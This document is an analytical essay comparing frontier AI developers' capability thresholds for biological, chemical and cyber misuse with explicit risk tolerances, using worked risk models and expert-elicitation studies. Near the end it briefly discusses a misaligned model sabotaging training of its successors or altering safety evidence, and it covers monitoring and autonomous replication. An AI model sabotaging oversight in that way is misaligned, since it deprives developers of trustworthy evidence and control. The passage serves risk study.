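Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A higher threshold covers novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise", the lack of which now prevents people from developing such weapons. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and that the attackers would be a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. In a world with only the best AI models of 2023, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

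The policy lists Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the whole industry in separate columns. The recommendation for known weapons comes close to a threshold for acceptable deployment. Under it, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it.

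For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models even against well-resourced attackers. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more types of use and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. In its plan for novel weapons, it does not repeat the expectation that it will meet the industry standard.

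OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021 and defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to suitable equipment.

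OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

This wording comes from version 2 of the framework, from 2025, which OpenAI may soon replace. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was in preparation. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met this threshold under the existing framework, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

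The replacement could rely more on arguments about risk. Later in September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI was working on a framework to codify these practices. But a safety case needs a definition of "safe enough", so relying on one would not by itself settle how much risk OpenAI tolerates.

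**Google.** Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework dates from 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this additional harm relative to a world without generative AI.

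In April, Google also introduced a lower Tracked Capability Level. At this level, a model's help to the same people creates a "material risk" of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google scales its safeguards and its process for accepting risk to this smaller harm.

Google's critical level is the closest in form to a risk threshold of those compared here, because it is based on expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity. But Google does not state how much expected harm is enough to reach that level. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000,000 people. The attack would be severe, but the model adds only one expected death, and it is unclear whether that is harm "at severe scale".

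Google also explicitly ties acceptable risk to capability. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company considers its risk acceptable because the model should lack the ability to contribute much to severe harm. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google releases it only after judging that the residual risk is acceptable. The company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often related incidents have happened. It acknowledges that this assessment is partly subjective and that it aims to balance safety with innovation. It does not set a level of residual risk that would rule out release.

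**Meta** starts from outcomes instead of abilities. In the version that METR quoted in 2025, these outcomes include the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to "low and moderate skill actors", the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled groups, and the development of high-impact weapons with new capabilities. Under each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small group with limited skills who can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures.

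Meta then rates a model as a moderate, high or critical risk, based on how much it would help bring about a scenario. The Frontier Model Forum explains that the rating accounts for how Meta plans to release the model. The same model could therefore receive a lower rating if it is available only through Meta's own service than if anyone can download its weights and remove the safeguards. This makes Meta's ratings a better guide to residual risk than a test of ability alone.

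But the rating doesn't include a likelihood. A critical rating also depends on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so Meta could give a model a lower rating because a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

Microsoft uses four levels, and its 2025 definition of low risk mixes a model's ability with its safeguards. A model counts as low risk for CBRN weapons if it "does not respond" to queries about attacks or gives only public information. Read literally, this definition would include a highly capable model that refuses every dangerous request, even though someone who undid its refusal training could get expert help from it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI avoid this problem by assessing what a model could do before they take its safeguards into account.

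Microsoft's high level includes "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person, such as someone with a scientific or technical education, who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI would call roughly the same person a novice, and Anthropic describes someone with an undergraduate science degree. Despite their different labels, the three companies seem most concerned about models helping the same kind of person make known weapons.

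### The thresholds and the six-part test

The table applies the six-part test for a complete statement of risk tolerance to four of the frameworks. It covers their rules for residual risk as well as their capability thresholds, because testing the thresholds alone would be unfair to the developers.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in scope | Attacks with chemical or biological weapons | Biological and chemical threats | CBRN attacks | Spread or development of chemical and biological weapons |
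| Severity | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse for novel weapons; "catastrophic" for known ones | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", or "significant" at the tracked level | "Catastrophic" |
| Likelihood | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Unit of exposure | Missing | Missing | One proposed deployment, with no period | One planned type of release, with no period |
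| Baseline | Absolute risk, with marginal risk as a possible further argument | Tools from 2021, with some allowance for competitors' models | No generative AI, with some allowance for other public models | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
| If the risk exceeds the limit | Stronger safeguards, and delay in some circumstances | No release until safeguards are sufficient | No external release until residual risk is acceptable | Development stops if safeguards cannot reduce a critical risk |

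All four developers specify the type of harm and some consequence, and none gives a tolerated likelihood. The other parts are half stated.

OpenAI defines severity most clearly, by giving figures for severe harm. The figures exclude small incidents, and after an attack outsiders could use them to judge whether it was the kind of event the company meant to prevent. But OpenAI does not state how high a likelihood of such an event it would accept.

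Developers also use similar words for very different amounts of harm. The Forum refers to the UK's National Risk Register, in which an event is catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic's comparison for novel weapons is the COVID-19 pandemic, from which countries have reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization. An attack that killed 20,000 people would be catastrophic by the UK government's definition and severe by OpenAI's, but far smaller than the pandemic.

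Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The plain meaning can cover harms that nobody foresaw, but readers can disagree about whether 20,000 deaths would count as catastrophic.

The baseline is difficult because developers often use one baseline for the ability and another for residual risk. OpenAI measures biological help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, so if successive models each help a little more, the company has to count all the help they give beyond those tools. When OpenAI decides on safeguards, though, it may take into account that a competitor has released a similar model without comparable protection. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must then confirm that weaker safeguards would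 not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", disclose the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

The Forum sees problems with both approaches. A fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors ignore the baseline. Assessing marginal risk takes competitors' actions into account, but it can lead to "risk creep", where many small increases add up. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is 1 in 1,000 and each new model raises it by 10%. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6 in 1,000, although each developer could truthfully report that its own model added little risk.

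Anthropic's risk reports partly address this. The company publishes one every three to six months and analyses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If its decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the report. The people who decide can then see both the absolute and the marginal risk, but the policy does not set a level of absolute risk above which marginal risk is no longer a sufficient argument for proceeding. Anthropic instead explains in each report whether the benefits justify the risks.

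### What "significantly" leaves open

Developers have defined the attacker and the basis for comparison more precisely than the amount of help a model must give. Anthropic specifies the attacker's education and budget, and OpenAI specifies which year's tools it uses for comparison. The help must be "significant", "meaningful" or enough to count as "uplift".

Suppose a model raises a science graduate's chance of making a working weapon from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The developer can accurately describe this as a tenfold increase, which sounds significant, or as a rise of less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which sounds negligible. It can choose between these descriptions after seeing its test results.

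The limit on residual risk is also vague. Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but people could disagree about whether an increase from 1 in 10,000 a year to 2 in 10,000 is significant. A numerical limit would settle that disagreement in advance, even if both sides' estimates were rough.

Vague wording has some advantages. A developer that learns of an unexpected route to a weapon can apply "significantly help" to it immediately, whereas a number tied to one kind of test might not cover it. A company may also reasonably hesitate to publish a precise figure that it has no good way to estimate. These reasons support careful wording of the ability more strongly than they support vague wording of the accepted risk, which the company chooses and does not have to estimate.

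Regulation has not pushed developers to be more specific so far. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, but estimates of risk are optional.

### How common the elements are and how the frameworks scored

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve companies' safety frameworks, covers nine elements. All twelve frameworks included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during evaluations. A tolerated level of risk is not among the nine elements. METR set out to record what the frameworks had in common, so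 this omission is consistent with the table above.

METR checked whether an element was present. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at SaferAI, went further in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, some weighted more heavily than others. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. The researchers published supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

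Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. It would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. Copying each other would therefore help companies less with setting a risk tolerance than with governance.

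Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues attribute the low scores to thresholds that use subjective terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They consider a tolerance complete only if it gives both a probability and a severity of harm.

The study gave partial credit for tolerances that a company only implied, probably because the researchers share Campos and colleagues' view that a developer's safeguards imply a tolerance. OpenAI's framework, for example, describes severe harm and requires that the risk of it be sufficiently minimized. A reader can infer what the company wants to prevent and that it will accept some remaining chance of it, but outsiders would not notice if that chance grew from one model to the next.

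The scoring criteria come from SaferAI's own framework, so a company that rejects its comparison with aviation and nuclear power could also reject the scores. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involved judgment and that they checked for the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing a numerical tolerance that is far too high. But the finding on risk tolerance depends less on the weights than the overall ranking does, since anyone can check that no tolerated likelihood appears in the documents.

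Since the study, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July, and Google released version 3.1 of its framework in April. Neither company added a numerical likelihood to its biological thresholds. Anthropic's main addition was regular risk reports, which bring its policy closer to the AI RMF because they assess residual risk directly. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment (goals that conflict with what the developer intended). Readers can debate whether the evidence supports that estimate, but they have no limit to compare it with, because the policy does not specify how unlikely such misalignment has to be.

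## Deriving a capability threshold from a tolerated level of risk

A developer could use a numerical limit on risk to set its capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe a procedure for this and point to a precedent in US nuclear regulation, where officials use numerical safety goals to decide whether power plants need new safety requirements.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

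The procedure has four steps:

1. Define a risk threshold for a particular harm.
2. Build a risk model that traces the paths from a model's abilities to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit if the developer added no safeguards. This level becomes the capability threshold.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit. The developer must have them in place once a model crosses the threshold.

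A complete risk model would include every path to the harm. Mapping them all is extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. To find the critical level of ability, a developer can use data on near misses and small-scale harm, extrapolate trends, and vary the inputs to see how much the result changes.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds only to help set them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. Developers should also consider expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having several layers of defense, when setting capability thresholds. A developer may keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk if the capability is very useful or there are good reasons to distrust the risk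 estimate.

This flexibility is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but a developer could use it to defend almost any threshold. Outsiders could judge the decision better if the developer published its calculation and its reasons for departing from the result.

Even a rough derivation could make a developer's thresholds more consistent. A company that sets its biological and cyber thresholds separately may unknowingly accept far more risk in one domain than in the other. A derivation can also show that a threshold is too strict, because a capability that looks alarming in isolation may add little risk if few attackers can get access to the model. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was.

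### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer will accept an added chance of at most 1 in 10,000 a year that someone carries out a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The limit applies to absolute risk, and the developer will not release a model that exceeds it.

A very simple risk model multiplies four factors:

Added risk per year ≈ N × a × u × (1 − m)

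- N is the number of people who intend such an attack and have access to the model.
- a is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year.
- u is the uplift in an attempt's chance of success.
- m is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop.

If N is 100 and a is 0.01, there is one attempt a year on average. The formula gives the expected number of extra successful attacks, which for numbers this small is almost the same as the chance of at least one.

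Without safeguards, m is 0 and the risk is 100 × 0.01 × u, which equals u. The risk reaches the limit when u is 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, one attempt in 100 gets through, so the developer can tolerate an uplift 100 times as large.

| Share of attempts stopped (m) | Highest tolerable uplift (u) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.1 percentage points |
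| 99% | 1 percentage point |
| 99.9% | 10 percentage points |

The developer could now write a policy with two capability thresholds. A model with an uplift above 0.01 percentage points needs safeguards that stop 99% of attempts. A model with an uplift above 1 percentage point needs safeguards that stop more than 99%, and the developer does not release it until those safeguards are ready.

Suppose the developer has released a model with an uplift of exactly 1 percentage point and safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, which puts the risk right at the limit. If N then rises to 1,000, the risk becomes 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the tolerance. The model's abilities have not changed, so it has crossed no capability threshold, and repeating the capability evaluations would not reveal the problem. To get back to the limit, the developer would have to stop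 99.9% of attempts or switch to a model with a tenth of the uplift.

Campos and colleagues include a similar calculation in their risk management framework, which translates a risk tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example through a model's score on a set of tasks, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator threshold and the control indicator threshold determines the third. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist for the most serious risks, so in practice a developer mainly has to limit capabilities. The developer can do most of this work, including the risk modeling and the choice of thresholds, before training a model.

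For given values of N and a, the tolerance and the uplift in the worked example determine how many attempts the safeguards must stop. If N rises tenfold, every pair of thresholds is out of date. A developer using this method therefore has to keep checking the parts of its risk model that don't depend on its own models.

The formula leaves out some effects. A more capable model might encourage more people to attempt an attack, so N and a could rise along with u. The safeguards might stop mostly clumsy attempts, leaving those most likely to succeed. A developer that wants to release a model can also lower the estimate without making any single number look implausible. If it halves N, a, u and the share of attempts that get through, the estimated risk falls to a sixteenth of its original value. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people assess different steps of an attack, so that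 no single assessor can easily steer the total.

### Working backwards from "significant" help

Outsiders cannot calculate a developer's risk tolerance from a published threshold worded as "significant" help. That wording gives only a vague value for u, and the other three factors are missing. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows the yearly risk just below such a threshold for three readings of "significant" and three rates of attempted attacks. It assumes that safeguards stop 99% of attempts.

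| Uplift that counts as "significant" | One attempt every 10 years | One attempt a year | Ten attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 percentage points | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The same sentence in a safety framework is compatible with risks that differ by a factor of 10,000, so a reader cannot infer a single risk tolerance from the wording. If the safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, every figure in the table is ten times higher.

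In the safety report it published with its Claude Opus 4.7 model in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave significant help with novel weapons if its threshold was read literally, and that this reading did not match the risks it was concerned about. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the report. Anthropic has since replaced the threshold's wording with the current one about scarce human expertise.

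A few developers have put numbers in their cyber thresholds or related definitions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), collects the following examples. Magic refers to a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs, and Meta to software flaws that would take human teams a month or more to find. An early version of OpenAI's framework referred to a doubling of an operator's productivity, but OpenAI later removed the figure. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The first three figures describe an ability, and xAI's describe severity. These numbers make the thresholds easier to apply, but none of them measures the likelihood of harm.

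### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

The worked example produces a threshold in percentage points of uplift, but developers' tests mostly produce scores on sets of tasks. Someone therefore has to estimate how much a model with a given score would raise an attacker's chance of success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the links between capability and risk are too complex for a direct formula and recommends expert elicitation, a structured method for collecting experts' estimates that is also used in the nuclear industry. The experts estimate each part of a risk model at several levels of capability, and researchers then fill in the estimates for the levels in between.

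In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tested this on one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large company, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would successfully develop and deploy the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put this chance at 25% if the group did not use an AI model.

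The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They spent about seven minutes on a first estimate, discussed it for five minutes and then revised it.

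The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a then-hypothetical model that could solve all of Cybench. Anterola and colleagues reported in July 2026 that scores on Cybench had reached about 93%, so if the experts were right, the higher range is the relevant one for current models.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development involves many connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence that a model can help with it. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining experts in Group A gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in Group B both gave 33%.

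Although both groups saw the same evidence, their disagreement would have a large effect on where a capability threshold was set. Campos and colleagues give the example of setting a risk indicator at the task that raises a criminal group's chance of deploying malware by 10 percentage points. In the pilot, that would mean a rise from 25% to 35%. All four experts then in Group A estimated at least 35% for the second puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes. Group B had still not reached 35% on the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest team about four hours.

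The sample was very small, and the discussions were short. Murray and colleagues also report that some participants felt pressure to raise their estimate with each harder puzzle. But the main disagreement was about what puzzle scores mean for real attacks, which a larger panel would not necessarily resolve. The researchers recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift studies that compare people working with and without a model.

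### Risk models for whole cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to complete attacks, modeling nine scenarios that range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The models are structured much like the worked example but measure harm in dollars a year.

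The researchers first used police statistics, industry reports and case studies to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers gained almost nothing from AI. They then estimated how the factors would change as models solved harder tasks in Cybench and BountyBench, a second benchmark based on real software flaws. Finally, they ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

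The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine provided estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. In this Delphi study, the experts made estimates separately, discussed them and then revised them. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a full set would have required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the researchers skipped factors that were already close to certain. For the other scenarios, they used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different kinds of security expert. A human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

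In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. In some scenarios AI mainly raised an attack's chance of success, and in others it mainly increased the number of attackers or the damage. A capability threshold based only on the chance of success would therefore miss part of the added risk.

The human and AI estimates for the ransomware scenario show how uncertain the totals are. The AI estimates of probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and 15% at most, but the AI estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the estimated increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder.

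Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. In the worked example, a tenfold error in N would change the highest tolerable uplift by a factor of ten. Still, published numbers let critics identify the factor they dispute, which they cannot do with a word such as "significant".

The researchers assumed that attackers had full access to a model's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model whose weights anyone can download. This amounts to setting m at 0, so the study's results could help a developer decide when safeguards are necessary, but not how strong they must be.

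### How strong the safeguards would have to be

Anterola and colleagues attempted that part of the calculation. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divided it among ten types of attack. They then estimated that the harm would increase by $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model with strong hacking abilities.

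The benchmark for acceptable harm was $1 billion a year. To keep harm below that level, safeguards and access controls would have to reduce attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. In the worked example's terms, m would have to be about 98.5%. This result is useful because an auditor could ask whether a company's identity checks, monitoring and filters achieve such a reduction.

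The figure is very uncertain. Cybercrime plausibly costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, and the estimated harm from AI scales with that cost. The developer could allow about 7% of public exposure at the low end, but only about 0.7% at the high end. Anterola and colleagues based many of the other inputs on their own judgment. They also ignored the help that AI gives defenders, which may be greatest against phishing and other common attacks. Those attacks accounted for nearly three quarters of the estimated harm.

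The $1 billion benchmark is also an imperfect measure of risk tolerance. It comes from California's Senate Bill 53, where it refers to the damage from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with the total damage from very many attacks, most of them small. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference.

They propose a capability threshold but do not derive it from the $1 billion. Their lowest threshold applies when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least some of the time, under fixed test conditions. They chose this point because no model before 2026 had managed it, and they write that the threshold would stand even if their harm estimates changed. This fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues that risk estimates should only inform a threshold. But the threshold would be the same whether society tolerated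 $1 million or $100 billion of added harm a year.

### Why biological thresholds are harder to derive

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological attacks and concluded that they could not yet derive a threshold. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

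The structure of an attack also affects how much a given capability raises the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply together the chances of success at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the planning stage and a 1% chance of completing a difficult practical stage. Perfect help with planning would only double the overall chance of success, while raising the chance at the practical stage from 1% to 10% would multiply the overall chance by ten.

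A model's score on biology questions may therefore be weak evidence about u if attackers mainly fail at practical work. However, attackers may have more than one way to complete a stage, and a risk model that includes only one would underestimate the danger. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening the practical barriers.

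Anthropic's trials come closest to measuring uplift across a whole attack. According to Anterola and colleagues, people who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning signal. The ratios came from small samples and were published without confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be due to chance.

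A ratio also does not give the value of u that the formula needs. Even if scores translated directly into success, doubling a 1 in 1,000,000 chance would add only 1 in 1,000,000, while doubling a 1 in 10 chance would add 1 in 10. Anthropic's signal may be a sensible reason to investigate a model further, but it does not correspond to any level of risk without a baseline chance of success.

Anterola and colleagues write that a future threshold would require estimates of uplift at the difficult stages, with uncertainty ranges, from a process that several companies accept. A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, is working on methods for making such estimates for the EU, and SaferAI is in charge of the risk modeling.

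### The state of the field

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best current methods for building risk models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define it.

Most risk models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an attacker with the skill to complete one stage of an attack is more likely to complete the next. But a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and experts would struggle to estimate all those relationships. The baseline is also disappearing, because as attackers adopt AI for routine work, researchers will find fewer attacks without it to use for comparison.

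In their Berkeley white paper, Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as a partial solution. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. When new evidence changes one variable, a computer updates the others. If a developer included N, the number of likely attackers, as a variable, a rise in N would change the estimated risk even if the model's abilities stayed the same. The developer would still need someone to notice the rise and a rule for responding to it.

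*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly finds little research that gives actual risk estimates for frontier AI, and little guidance on presenting such estimates without reducing them to a simple score that hides their uncertainty.

### What developers have published

No frontier developer appears to have published a derivation of a capability threshold from a tolerated likelihood of harm. Developers' safety frameworks do not state the tolerated likelihood that such a derivation would need. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues wrote that companies had produced their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

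A developer would also find it hard to complete the calculation alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about the number, abilities and motives of malicious actors. In the worked example, a company could estimate u and m from its own tests but would probably need a government's help to estimate N and a.

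## Whether capability tracks risk closely enough

No developer has published the calculation that would connect its capability thresholds to a tolerated level of risk. That may not matter if the thresholds already lead to the decisions that a stated tolerance would. The argument for letting them stand in for a tolerance has four premises:

1. A risk tolerance matters only through the decisions it changes.
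2. A model's capabilities track its risk closely enough.
3. A developer can measure capability more reliably than risk.
4. Crossing a threshold changes what the developer does.

If all four are true, a capability threshold paired with safeguards can serve as the risk tolerance that the AI RMF asks for.

The first premise is mostly right. Drivers can obey a speed limit without knowing how many road deaths the government tolerates, but the engineers who set the limit need some idea of that number to judge whether the limit is too high. A stated tolerance also lets people outside a company see how much risk it expects them to bear. Both uses affect decisions only indirectly, so the premise holds better for the staff who apply a threshold than for anyone who has to check or revise it.

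The second premise requires only that a capability threshold sort models into roughly the same two groups as a limit on risk would. Risk doesn't have to rise in step with capability. A false alarm occurs when a model above the threshold poses acceptable risk, and the developer spends time and money unnecessarily. A miss occurs when a model below the threshold poses too much risk, and the public is exposed to it.

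### Where a missing ability limits the risk

A model without useful knowledge or skill can't help someone build a weapon. Koessler and colleagues call capabilities a key risk factor, and even an imperfect proxy for risk, because many have both good and bad uses. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins.

This reasoning is most convincing when the ability is absent. In the formula from the worked example, an uplift of zero makes the added risk zero, however many people want to carry out an attack and however weak the safeguards are. A developer that can show the ability is absent therefore doesn't need to estimate the other terms.

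Anthropic relies on the link between capability and risk in its recommendations on misaligned AI systems. It wants developers to make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument can be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". Once the risk is harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to include some combination of monitoring, limits on what the systems can access, and evidence that they don't tend to deceive or sabotage.

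A model that falls below a threshold can still pose a risk. Developers set their thresholds at "significant" or "meaningful" help, so a model just under the threshold still gives some help, and a small amount of help to a very large number of attackers could add up to a large risk. Developers also test only for the abilities in their risk models, so they will not check whether an AI model can cause a catastrophe by a route nobody has thought of.

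When a model crosses a threshold, the developer knows only that the model could contribute to severe harm, and the threshold may turn out to be too strict. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned it into a checkpoint that calls for more testing, because it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required stronger safeguards. Under the original rule, a model with those abilities would have triggered the safeguards unnecessarily.

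### Equal ability, different risk

Besides capability, Koessler and colleagues list factors such as the number, capacity and willingness of malicious users and how well prepared society is. Access also matters, so Meta considers its release plans when it rates a model.

A developer that offers a model only through its own website can screen requests and ban users. One that publishes the weights can do neither, and it can't recall the copies if someone discovers a dangerous use. A capability test gives the same result in both cases. In October 2024, Anthropic's policy began to account for some of this difference in the safeguards it required. A model on general release had to withstand intensive attempts to break its protections, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and sufficiently trusted users.

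The number of people with access to a model can affect risk as much as the kind of access they have. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Its risk model for chemical and biological weapons depended on large numbers of users, so it judged that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change the risk much, even though a stolen model would be just as capable. This judgment assumes that the thief would not pass the weights on to thousands of others.

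A war or a new extremist movement could increase the number of people who want to carry out an attack, and capability evaluations would not reveal that increase, as in the worked example. Public defenses can change too. A model that is good at finding flaws in hospital software is more dangerous in a country where hospitals take six months to install updates than in one where they take two days.

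Permissions matter most inside the companies that build the models. A model that has few chances to do lasting damage when it answers customers' questions might also write code for training its successor, with access to sensitive systems. Anthropic considers such internal use the most likely near-term setting for sabotage, because a model in wide use at an AI company could influence how the company trains later models and alter the evidence about whether they are safe. It also notes that internal tools may be less restricted than the products it sells.

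A defender of capability thresholds can reply that the developer should assume the worst plausible conditions, with many hostile users, poor public defenses and no safeguards. A threshold low enough for those conditions would produce few misses but many false alarms, and a company under commercial pressure might respond by raising the threshold. Conditions could also become worse than the developer assumed.

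The reply works better for some factors than for others. A developer decides who can use its model and what permissions the model has, so it can write those conditions into the safeguards that a threshold triggers. It cannot control how many people want to build a weapon or how quickly hospitals update their software. For those factors, it needs either a wide margin of safety or someone who watches for changes and has the authority to reopen the decision.

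### What a model tends to do

A model's propensity is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the intention, so propensity matters mainly in how readily the model refuses. When a model acts on its own, as an agent that runs commands and edits files, its propensity partly determines how often harm occurs.

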